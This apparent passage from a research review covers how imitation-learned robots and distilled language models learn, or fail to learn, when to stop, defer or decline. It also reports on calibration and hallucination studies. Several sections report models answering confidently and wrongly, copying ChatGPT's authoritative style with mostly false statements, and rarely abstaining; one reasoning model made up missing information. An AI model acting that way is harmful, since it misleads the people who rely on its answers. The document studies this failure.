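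The error rate ε is now measured in the situations that the imitator itself gets into. If the expert could recover from any single mistake while losing at most u points, the expected loss is at most about u · ε · T, which grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. If u is 5, the expected loss is at most about half a point on the 100-step task and one point on the 200-step task. This advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as the number of steps left, and the bound grows with the square of T again.

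These are worst-case bounds, and later theoretical results are more favorable to cloning. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) cites 2024 work by Foster and colleagues in which the number of demonstrations a clone needs does not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total penalty for a run has a fixed upper limit.

DAgger doesn't teach deferral, though. Each label records what the expert would do, even if the imitator can't do it safely, as when the steadier teacher chooses the narrow bridge. DAgger reduces the number of situations for which the imitator has no guidance, but the imitator still acts when it meets one.

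### Stopping where the demonstrations no longer settle the matter

Goel and colleagues study imitators that are allowed to stop. In their example, a car that learned on dry, sunny roads is driven into a blizzard, where an ordinary clone might attempt a normal turn and crash. Many policies, or rules for choosing actions, can match everything the expert did in the sun but act differently in snow. Even an infinite number of demonstrations without snow gives no reason to prefer one of these policies to another. An imitator that must always act has to pick one, and may pick the wrong one.

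Their imitator therefore has two parts, a policy and a rule for when to stop, and it has to meet two requirements. Completeness means that it has at most a small probability of stopping at any point during a run in its training environment. Soundness means that in the new environment, until it stops, its expected performance is at most slightly worse than the expert's over the same steps. An imitator could satisfy soundness alone by always stopping at once, which would make it useless, or completeness alone by never stopping, which may be dangerous.

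The imitator learns from recordings of the same expert in two environments. Recordings from the training environment include both the situations and the expert's actions. Recordings from the new environment include the situations but not the actions, like dashcam footage that shows the road but not the steering wheel.

The SeqRejectron algorithm first gathers all the candidate policies that match the expert's action at every step of the training demonstrations. It then picks one to act and a small group of others as validators. The imitator continues as long as every validator would choose the same action as the acting policy, and it stops at the first disagreement.

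Suppose all the demonstrations come from roads with lanes 3.6 meters wide. One policy keeps the car midway between the lane lines, and another keeps the middle of the car 1.8 meters from the right-hand line. Both fit the demonstrations perfectly because they steer to the same place on those roads. In a new town with different trees and houses but the same lanes, they still agree, so the car drives on. Where a lane narrows to 3 meters, the first policy aims for a point 1.5 meters from the right-hand line, while the second still aims for 1.8 meters. The demonstrations don't show which policy the expert follows, so the car stops.

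SeqRejectron can go wrong when the acting policy departs from the expert before any validator disagrees with it. The expert's own policy is one of those that fit the demonstrations, but the algorithm can't tell which. Suppose 99 validators and the expert's policy were all drawn at random from the same mixture of fitting policies. On any given route, each of the 100 would be equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the chance that the expert's policy would be strictly first is at most 1 in 100. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, extends the argument to an expert who is not a random draw by showing that some way of choosing the validators works about as well whichever fitting policy the expert follows. The algorithm can find this way of choosing them because the recordings from the new environment show which situations the expert's routes pass through.

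The number of validators depends on how much risk the designer accepts, not on the length of the task. With n recordings of each kind, both the stopping rate in training and the extra cost in the new environment shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many recordings halve them. For experts who vary their actions at random, the algorithm adds up small differences between the policies' probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues also prove a guarantee for handing control to the expert when the algorithm stops. It covers the cost of the whole trip, so the imitator can't meet it by steering the car into a hopeless position and then stopping.

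Neither requirement limits how often the imitator stops in the new environment. An imitator that stopped at every street corner there would meet both. Bounding this rate requires a limit on how much the two environments differ. The framework also assumes that an action has the same result no matter who chose it. A robot with a weaker grip than its teacher could agree with every validator and still drop the cup. SeqRejectron locates the point where the imitator can no longer predict what the expert would do, which is one part of the imitator's competence limit.

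### A pause copied without its reason

SeqRejectron's stopping rule is based on disagreement between policies, so the expert never has to demonstrate stopping. A robot might also learn to stop from an expert who sometimes does. The simplest case is a pause, and an entry in a 2026 robotics competition shows how copying one can go wrong.

*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that finished second among 16 teams in MetaFine, a competition with five simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as flipping a switch and fitting letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 millimeters of clearance. The teacher was a program that read the exact position of every object from the simulator. The student had no memory and received only an image from a camera on the robot's hand, the angles of the robot's joints and a code for the instruction. It predicted its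 next 32 movements, carried out the first eight, and then predicted again from new inputs.

The teacher paused at certain points to let things settle, for as long as 13 to 25 steps. After placing a peg, for instance, it held still for 10 to 15 steps before opening the gripper. One student failed all 240 attempts at the letter task, usually because it placed the peg correctly and then held it until time ran out.

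The recordings contained many images of a placed peg labeled "hold". When the student saw such an image, it held still for eight steps, looked again, saw the same image, and held still again. The teacher had ended the pause based on elapsed time, which is the hidden information here because the images don't show it. The student never let go because it always made the same prediction for a given image. If it had chosen actions at random, in the same proportions as the teacher, it would eventually have let go.

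Zhang and colleagues removed most of the waiting by limiting pauses to three steps and having the teacher release each peg as soon as it was in place. Together with other changes to the data, this raised successes on the letter task from 34 to 61 out of 80, with 6 percent fewer training runs. The student no longer stalled, but it had not learned what the pauses were for.

The corrections caused a related fault. When a student got into difficulty, the teacher took over and always began by raising the hand 2 centimeters, whereas in ordinary demonstrations it went straight down to the peg. A student trained on both hovered 1.5 to 2 centimeters above the peg in 48 of its 83 failures, because the upward and downward motions it had learned canceled out at that height. After the researchers made the corrections start from the current height and added another round of them, the number of attempts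 in which the student never grasped the peg fell from 88 to 11 out of 480.

Researchers who record human operators often avoid such stalls by leaving pauses out of the data. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) recorded movements only while the operator held down a trigger, which left out moments when the operator stopped the robot or shifted their grip on the controller. This is sensible for teaching movement, but it also leaves out any stop the operator makes because something looks wrong, just as forum posts leave out readers who stay silent because they don't know an answer.

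### Demonstrated refusals

Demonstrations can also label deferral explicitly. Wu, Zhou and colleagues did this in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) for robots that answer questions about a building they have seen. Of the 500 questions they collected that people might ask such a robot, 32.4 percent lacked something the robot would need to answer them. They then built a test with 1,636 answerable questions and 1,636 that call for abstention. One of the latter asks what a teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear, and another asks what is on the white cabinet in a room with several white cabinets.

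People abstained on 91 percent of the questions that called for it. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 43 percent. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The more lasting result comes from fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples of when to answer and when to abstain.

| System | Abstained when it should (%) | Right choice between answering and abstaining (%) |
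|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 26.9 | 59.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the correct images | 83.3 | 86.5 |
| Fine-tuned with random images | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuned with no images | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Simple word-counting classifier | 85.1 | 85.9 |

The fine-tuned model learned that questions containing certain words, such as "who" or "design", usually called for abstention. It therefore seemed able to tell when to abstain, but it did just as well with random images or none at all, and a classifier that used only the words of the question nearly matched it. The model gave the same response to the same question in different rooms, although whether the robot can answer should depend on what it has seen.

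This experiment shows that a student model can reproduce both the rate and the pattern of demonstrated deferrals on a test without using the evidence that justified them. It doesn't prove that demonstrations can't teach deferral. The answerable questions came from an older test and the unanswerable ones from new annotators, so the model could use differences in wording as a shortcut. Pairing each question with two rooms, one where the robot can answer it and one where it can't, would remove that shortcut.

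### When a person takes the controls

A person who watches a robot work and steps in when it is about to fail responds to the robot's limits, whereas a person demonstrating the task alone shows their own. In 2019, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger, or "human-gated" DAgger, which relies on such interventions. In ordinary DAgger, the expert has to say what they would do while the imitator is partly or wholly in control, which is awkward for a person used to feeling the car respond. In HG-DAgger, the person leaves the car alone until it seems headed for trouble, then takes the wheel, brings it back to safety and lets go. The imitator then trains on what the person did while in control. In tests with a simulated and a real car, HG-DAgger did better than both cloning and DAgger.

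HG-DAgger also uses the timing of the takeovers. The student consists of several networks, and the system records how much they disagree whenever the person steps in. It uses these records to set a disagreement threshold above which a situation counts as risky. The takeovers therefore provide some information about the limit of the student's competence, but this information goes out of date because each round of training moves the limit.

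Moletta and colleagues tested takeovers on robot arms. They trained a policy on 20 ordinary demonstrations and ran it while an operator watched. When the operator saw it going wrong, they pressed a trigger, guided the robot back to a good position and released it. The system saved these corrections along with the camera images from just before each one. The researchers retrained the policy after 20 takeovers, ran it again, and collected 20 more. For comparison, they trained other policies on the same total number of ordinary demonstrations.

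| Task | 40 ordinary | 20 ordinary, 20 takeovers | 60 ordinary | 20 ordinary, 40 takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice moved in 45 seconds | 19.8 g | 35.4 g | 41.0 g | 49.2 g |
| Pen in box, camera on arm | 60% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| Pen in box, camera on scene | 40% | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Folding trousers, camera on arm | 57.5% | 70% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Folding trousers, camera on scene | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

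The policies trained with takeovers did better in every comparison, although each figure comes from only ten trials. They also needed less of the operator's time. For the rice task, the set with 40 takeovers lasted 466 seconds, compared with 869 seconds for 60 ordinary demonstrations.

The robot in these experiments learned to need help less often but not to ask for it, and an operator had to watch the whole time and decide when to take over. Moletta and colleagues looked for a signal that could help with this. They measured how far the robot's current view was from its training data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the data's features vary together. In one rice trial, a weak policy's distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon strayed outside the bowl and the robot got stuck. Two better policies began the same trial at about 40 and stayed much lower than the weak one.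 But the distance also jumped when a robot stopped abruptly and shook its camera, and it couldn't be used to explain why one good policy did better than another.

### Robots that learn when to ask

An operator doesn't have to keep watching a robot that asks for help. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) decides when to ask by estimating novelty and risk. It measures novelty by how much several copies of the policy disagree about what to do. To estimate risk, it learns from the outcomes of earlier attempts to predict how likely the robot is to complete the task from its current state. It gives the operator control when either novelty or risk is too high, and returns control to the robot once the danger has passed.

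The designer decides how often the robot may call on a person, based on how much human time is available, and the system adjusts its thresholds to match. The robot's own record determines when it defers. ALVINN's reconstruction error measured novelty but not risk, which can be high even in familiar situations. For example, a robot may have seen a narrow gap many times and still hit the sides.

With a person available to help, robots using ThriftyDAgger completed every trial of the simulated and physical tasks in the original experiments. In another experiment, each of ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the people did 58 percent better at the game and the robots did 80 percent better at their task than with the next best method. However, success rates with help available measure the robot and the person together, and a robot that asked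 for help at every difficult moment could also score 100 percent.

*Help, Anna!*, a 2019 paper by Khanh Nguyen and Hal Daumé III, trained a simulated robot to ask for help by imitating a teacher program. The robot searched a building for an object and could request directions from a simulated assistant. The teacher, which knew the correct route, labeled the moments when the robot should ask, such as when it had wandered off the route, had stopped making progress, or was unsure and about to go the wrong way. The robot learned to predict these labels from what it could see. It found the object more often than the comparison robots did in both familiar and new buildings, but its own success rate was far lower in new ones.

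This is behavior cloning of deferral, and it avoids the problem that an expert who never asks for help provides no examples of asking. The teacher program had the route and never needed directions. It labeled the student's difficulties, which it could detect because it had both the student's position and the right answer. These labels are easy to produce in a simulator, but a human expert would have to watch the student and judge when it was lost, as in a takeover.

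### Alarms for a finished policy

Some systems leave the policy as it is and add a failure detector, as Pomerleau did. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for robots that plan a short sequence of movements at a time. At every step, the robot makes a new plan that overlaps with the one from the step before. Normally the two plans nearly agree, but if a cup slips, the robot suddenly revises its plan. The detector computes the average squared difference between the overlapping parts and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

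The researchers set the detector's threshold using ten successful runs, so nobody has to collect failures. Only one moment in a thousand in those runs would exceed it. When they allowed five in a hundred, the detector became almost useless because harmless changes of plan between stages of a task also set it off.

The researchers tested the new detector on six two-armed tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer. It caught 92 percent of failed runs and correctly raised no alarm on 98 percent of successful ones. FAIL-Detect, the best earlier method they tried, caught 91 percent of failed runs but raised no alarm on only 66 percent of successful ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 0.95 for the new detector and 0.78 for FAIL-Detect, while guessing would score 0.5. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.58 and raised a false alarm on every successful run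 of a towel-folding task. Like ALVINN's reconstruction error, that distance measures how unfamiliar a scene is, and many unfamiliar scenes cause a robot no difficulty.

In Rewind-IL, the alarm makes the robot try again instead of calling a person. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model, which can interpret video, picks out points in the demonstrations where a stage of the task was safely complete, such as just after a grasp. When the alarm sounds, the robot moves back to the last of these points it passed and makes a new plan.

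| Method | Success, undisturbed (%) | Success, with a person interfering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| FAIL-Detect, return to a safe position | 74.2 | 67.5 |
| New detector, back up until the alarm clears | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| New detector, return to a safe position | 80.0 | 76.7 |

Backing up only until the alarm cleared was hardly better than doing nothing, because it left the robot on the path that had led to the failure. Where the robot returned to mattered more than which detector it used. Something similar probably applies to handing over to a person, since an alarm is of little use once the car has left the road.

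The detector did worst on towel folding, where it caught only half of the failures, because cloth behaves unpredictably and the robot's plans vary even when nothing is wrong. A consistency check can also miss a policy that is consistently wrong, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge when they suggest combining it with other signals. The MetaFine student that held its peg until time ran out kept planning to hold still, so this detector would probably not have raised an alarm.

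## Small language models trained on ChatGPT's and DeepSeek-R1's answers

A language model that learns from a larger model's answers receives only text. The larger model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers in its network, and a written answer does not show which facts the larger model needed to produce it. In the earlier formula, x is the question and h is the larger model's knowledge.

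### ChatGPT's style without its facts

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models came close to ChatGPT in quality. Vicuna's developers put theirs at 90 percent. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how much such models had actually learned. They gathered about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material.

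About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the largest student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The results were less favorable on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

| Imitation data | 7B student, right (%) | 13B student, right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
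| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 percent. Training on the broad mix made the student models worse, which Gudibande and colleagues attributed to the mismatch between chatty training data and a test that calls for short answers. As they added more of the same data, the crowd's ratings stayed flat, and scores for knowledge, coding and mathematics stayed flat or fell. A larger base model raised both the ratings and the scores.

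The narrow data in the last row did improve the score on Natural Questions. But that benchmark counts only right answers and doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so the improvement is consistent with Schulman's argument that unfamiliar answers teach a model to make things up.

The students did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the 13B model also used a list 13 percent of the time before imitation training and 81 percent of the time after training on the most data. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it used a list 83 percent of the time. GPT-4, serving as judge, rated the tone as authoritative in 57 percent of the model's answers before imitation training, 99 percent after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, and 98 percent of ChatGPT's answers. Asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, a student gave an overview, a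 numbered list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but almost every statement in its answer was wrong. Nobody counted how often the students said "I don't know", but they had clearly learned to sound as sure as ChatGPT, which knew much more.

The students easily learned one kind of deferral from ChatGPT. ChatGPT often refuses requests for offensive material, and the students' output became less toxic as they trained on more of its answers. Both models can read the request, and whether it is offensive doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

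### Why reasoning is easier to copy than facts

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation closes little or none of the gap to the teacher on tasks the training data barely covers. Reasoning models have since shown how much of the gap imitation can close on tasks the data covers well. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one called R1 in January 2025, along with smaller models fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from an intermediate version of R1. About 600,000 of these examples contained long chains of reasoning.

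In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two of these students, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the 32B student was right 65.7 percent of the time and R1 68.0 percent. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba made from the same base model by ordinary instruction tuning, was right 9.7 percent of the time. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the 32B student was right only 7.3 percent of the time, against R1's 29.7 percent.

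Written working helps because it shows the student some of the steps the teacher would otherwise do out of sight. Suppose a student can't multiply 47 by 36 in one step. If the teacher writes only "1,692", the student has to guess how to get there. But if the teacher writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410, 47 × 6 is 282, and the two add up to 1,692, each step follows from text the student can see and is small enough for it to carry out. A stranger's birthday can't be broken into steps like this, so written working doesn't help a student that hasn't stored the date.

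Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that worked solutions can improve a student model even when they reach the wrong answer. They had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, of which 22,222 reached the correct answer and 25,778 did not. Students trained only on the incorrect solutions scored 97.7 percent as high on mathematics tests as students trained only on the correct ones. They also improved on the problems whose wrong answers they had studied, with one 4B model gaining 21.5 percentage points, compared with 23.3 for a model trained on correct solutions. If the students had been memorizing answers, their scores on those problems should have fallen sharply.

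Yu and colleagues inferred that students mainly learn how to organize knowledge they already have into a long solution. A solution with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of sound steps, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a continuing dispute over whether such training adds new reasoning ability or mainly teaches the outward form of reasoning. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that students may fail to learn from solutions that are too complex for them, and that the teacher's performance limits how well they can perform.

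A newer student also improved at reasoning while its recall got worse. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) trained a 35B model on the answers of a teacher with 2.4 trillion parameters. The student's score rose from 83.3 to 88.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 47.4 to 63.8 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but fell from 20.9 to 18.7 on SimpleQA. Each training question concerned a document supplied with it, in which the researchers had changed names and numbers so that the question couldn't be answered from memory. They kept a question only if the teacher did well with the document and badly without it. Because the document contained everything the student needed, this training is good for teaching reasoning but, by design, teaches almost no facts about the world.

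He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, found the same split when students copied a teacher's probabilities instead of its written answers. They also measured how often a small model lacks the facts that a larger one is uncertain about. They sorted factual questions into five groups by a 7B model's uncertainty about the first token of the answer, then checked which answers a 1B model had learned from ordinary pretraining. The 1B model had learned 67 percent of the facts in the group with the lowest uncertainty and 5 percent in the group with the highest.

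Because of this overlap, a teacher that declined whenever it was unsure would usually decline questions that a smaller student can't answer either, so copying which questions it declined would be a reasonable start. But the student still didn't know a third of the facts the larger model was most certain of, and if it copied the teacher faithfully, it would guess when asked about them.

### Declining as rarely as the teacher

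Zeng and colleagues counted how often models declined to answer on two factual tests. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, which its creators selected because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong. FreshQA is much smaller and includes questions whose answers change over time and questions that rest on a false premise. R1 declined 81 questions across the two tests, its 32B student declined 76, and its 14B student declined 102. Instruction-tuned models built on the same 32B and 14B bases declined 2,492 and 1,136, respectively.

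| Model before reasoning training | Instruction-tuned model | Trained on reasoning traces | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 43 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 1,107 | 78 | not tested |

At first sight, the 32B student has copied the deferral rate of its teacher, R1, without R1's knowledge. Both models answered more than 98 percent of SimpleQA questions, but the student was right about a quarter as often as R1. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, would give R1 about −40 per 100 questions and the student about −85.

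The instruction-tuned 32B model was no more knowledgeable than the student. On questions that both attempted, it got 17.4 percent right and the student got 17.5 percent. On questions that only the student attempted, the student got about 90 right (3.7 percent) and more than 2,300 wrong. The instruction-tuned model had therefore mostly declined questions that the student couldn't answer.

R1 itself did better on the equivalent questions. Of those that DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model from the same company, had declined, it answered 11.4 percent correctly, but it still got nearly nine in ten wrong. About 70 percent of R1's SimpleQA answers were wrong, and it withheld almost none. R1 therefore lacks a good sense of when to defer, and even a student that copied it perfectly could not have learned one from it.

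### Did the students copy the rate?

The main comparison is between two ways of training the same base model, so it doesn't show that the students lost a tendency to decline. Alibaba's instruction tuning may have taught its models to decline, while DeepSeek's students started from the base models and never had that training. Zeng and colleagues checked this with two students that started from instruction-tuned models, shown in the last two rows of the table. The 32B model went from declining 2,492 questions to declining 43, and the 70B model from 1,107 to 78. Training on reasoning traces can therefore make a model decline far less often than it did before.

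That doesn't prove the students got their new rate from R1. The counts for teacher and student are close, but both are near zero, as they would be for any two models that almost always answer. Zeng and colleagues reported only totals, so whether R1 and its students declined the same questions remains untested.

The low rate could also come from the kind of problems used in training. Mathematics and coding problems have definite answers, and a collection of successful solutions contains few examples of giving up. R1, the teacher, declined only 81 questions, while its instruction-tuned relative V3 declined 480. *AbstentionBench* found a similar effect in Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The model abstained less often after the stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers, in which it had no teacher's solutions to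 copy.

Reinforcement learning after distillation left the counts almost unchanged, at 103 for the 14B model and 63 for the 32B model. This result does not fairly test Schulman's proposal that a model could learn its limits from scores on its own answers. His proposal requires a wrong answer to score worse than no answer, and a reward for correct answers alone does not do that.

The test's wording may also have contributed. Zeng and colleagues asked every model for its "best guess" and a confidence score. The instruction-tuned models still declined thousands of questions, but the reasoning models may have followed the request more literally.

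The wording can't be the whole explanation, because *AbstentionBench* found fewer abstentions with different questions and prompts. It compared R1's 70B student and s1.1, a 32B reasoning model, with the instruction-tuned models they started from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. They did worse even on math and science problems from which the researchers had removed necessary information. In one case, s1.1 made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem. With more room to reason, s1.1 got more answerable problems right but abstained no more often on the unanswerable ones, and less often on one test. The chains of reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but the final answers remained definite.

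Reasoning training does not inevitably lead to a low rate of declining questions. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated. Researchers could test copying directly by training the same student model separately on answers from two teachers that reason equally well but decline at different rates. The two students should differ in the same way if the rate comes from the teacher, but both should rarely decline if it comes from training on problems that all have answers.

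### Better calibrated in mathematics, worse on obscure facts

In competition mathematics, the 32B student was much better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.240 against 0.752. On SimpleQA, the student's ECE was 0.702 and R1's was 0.324. The student's confidence may reflect its limits in mathematics but not in recall, or its confidence may hardly change between the two tasks while its accuracy does.

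A model's average stated confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The sums below are therefore rough estimates of each model's average stated confidence. The figures for TriviaQA, a test of easier general knowledge, and NonambigQA, a selection of unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, come from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

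| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned 32B, AIME | 9.7 | 0.752 | 85 |
| 32B student, AIME | 65.7 | 0.240 | 90 |
| 32B student, TriviaQA | 72.7 | 0.042 | 77 |
| 32B student, NonambigQA | 49.1 | 0.195 | 69 |
| 32B student, SimpleQA | 7.3 | 0.702 | 78 |
| R1, AIME | 68.0 | 0.136 | 82 |
| R1, SimpleQA | 29.7 | 0.324 | 62 |

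In mathematics, the student seems to have been about as confident as the instruction-tuned model. Its ECE was lower mainly because it got many more problems right. On the three factual tests, its accuracy ranged from 7 to 73 percent, but its average confidence appears to have stayed around 70 to 80 percent. It was well calibrated on TriviaQA because its accuracy there happened to fall in that range. Yoon and colleagues noticed that it rarely gave a confidence below 55 percent. The two groups used different prompts, so small differences between their figures mean little.

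The student also seems to have been more confident than R1 on SimpleQA, although it knew much less, so it had not simply copied R1's stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related danger in systems that act over many steps: a confidence estimate fitted to a teacher will be too optimistic wherever the teacher can succeed but the student can't. According to the survey, hardly anyone has tested whether smaller student agents inherit a teacher's calibration.

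To test whether a model is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, researchers pick one right and one wrong answer at random and record how often the right one has the higher confidence. Average confidence and ECE don't measure this. Guessing gives 50 percent. In competition mathematics, the figure was 70 percent for the instruction-tuned 32B model and 81 percent for the student. On SimpleQA, it was about 61 percent for both. Distillation therefore made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, beyond the improvement that came from getting more problems right, but not on obscure facts.

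The copied habit of checking may explain the difference. A student that has learned to test its solutions can discover that its calculation doesn't work, and the result of that test depends on the student's ability rather than the teacher's. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, and worsened when the researchers removed steps such as exploring alternatives. Such steps also helped with familiar facts. When asked about a reform in ancient Athens, the student became more confident in its answer, Cleisthenes, after recalling something else he had done, and less confident after considering Pericles. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the instruction-tuned model.

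A small model can copy the words "wait, let me check", but checking a fact in this way requires knowing related facts, and the model may know none about the obscure subjects in SimpleQA. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that distilled models answering factual questions often tried what looked like new lines of reasoning but kept returning to the same mistaken idea.

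Yao and colleagues also found that five distilled models all got fewer questions right, on average across SimpleQA and TriviaQA, than the models they came from. The 32B student of R1 fell from 9.7 to 7.4 percent on SimpleQA and from 64.1 to 63.0 percent on TriviaQA, while an 8B student fell from 63.2 to 47.2 percent on TriviaQA. Models that had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. However, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) cautions that such comparisons change the data, the rewards and the training method at once, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

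### A newer student with knowledge it doesn't state

The same overconfidence appears in Qwen3-14B, which Yao and colleagues class as a distilled model. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 questions from each of four factual tests and asked the model each question ten times. It was right 72.9 percent of the time on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.178, and 6.6 percent of the time on a checked version of SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.661. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, shows that its average confidence fell from at most about 91 percent on TriviaQA to about 73 percent on SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell by 66 points.

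Xi and colleagues then looked for a better signal inside the model. They recorded its internal activity just after it finished reasoning and before it answered, and trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the answer would be right. Although they trained the probe only on TriviaQA questions, its ECE was 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.075 on SimpleQA. It mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. That ability is more useful for deciding when to decline than picking the right answer from several attempts at one question, which the probe did much less well.

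So this student had fairly accurate internal information about its competence limit but did not use it when stating its confidence. Yao and colleagues had found that distilled models partly lose such information. Both results can be true, because a partial loss may leave enough information for a probe to read accurately, and Xi's group did not measure how much of it the model had before distillation.

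Xi and colleagues also tried to teach a model to state the probe's confidence estimates. They replaced each stated confidence in Qwen3-14B's own reasoning traces with the probe's estimate, then fine-tuned the base model on the edited traces. Average ECE on tests other than TriviaQA fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Fine-tuning on the unedited traces left the model nearly as badly calibrated as before.

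## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Nobody had checked which facts in ChatGPT's and R1's answers were already known to the models trained on them. To test Schulman's argument, researchers have to find out what a model knows before they train it, then change only the unknown facts in the training data or the answers attached to them.

### Models learn new facts late, and at a cost

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, on short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company, including some it could not already answer. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers from the model to each question, varying the examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if at least one answer was right and as unknown otherwise. By this measure, 36 percent of the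 questions were about unknown facts.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Every answer in these sets was correct. The copies learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when a copy could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did neither good nor harm, since leaving them out gave almost the same accuracy. The harm came later, as the copies went on to learn them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

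accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If a model learns unknown facts that make up a tenth of its training set, its accuracy on other questions falls by about 0.8 percentage points.

The losses included facts that the model had known well. A copy trained for 50 passes on unknown facts alone correctly answered 56 percent of the questions in the best-known category, compared with 98 percent for a copy trained on facts from that category. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from training, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in what it knew, as Schulman had suggested.

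They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown facts, which made up half of the training set, with "I don't know". Converted to answers per 100 test questions, their results were:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, best point in training | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answers, after 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know", best point in training | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
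| "I don't know", after 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At its best point, the relabeled model lost about 7 right answers and avoided about 35 wrong ones. The labels came from testing the model's own knowledge, whereas an expert's "I don't know" would mark gaps in the expert's knowledge.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether the placement of those labels matters. They used Meta's Llama 2 7B and questions from TriviaQA. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the original model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data:

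- True answers throughout.
- Matched labels, with "I don't know" on every unfamiliar question and true answers on the rest.
- Scattered labels, with the same number of "I don't know" answers placed without regard to familiarity.

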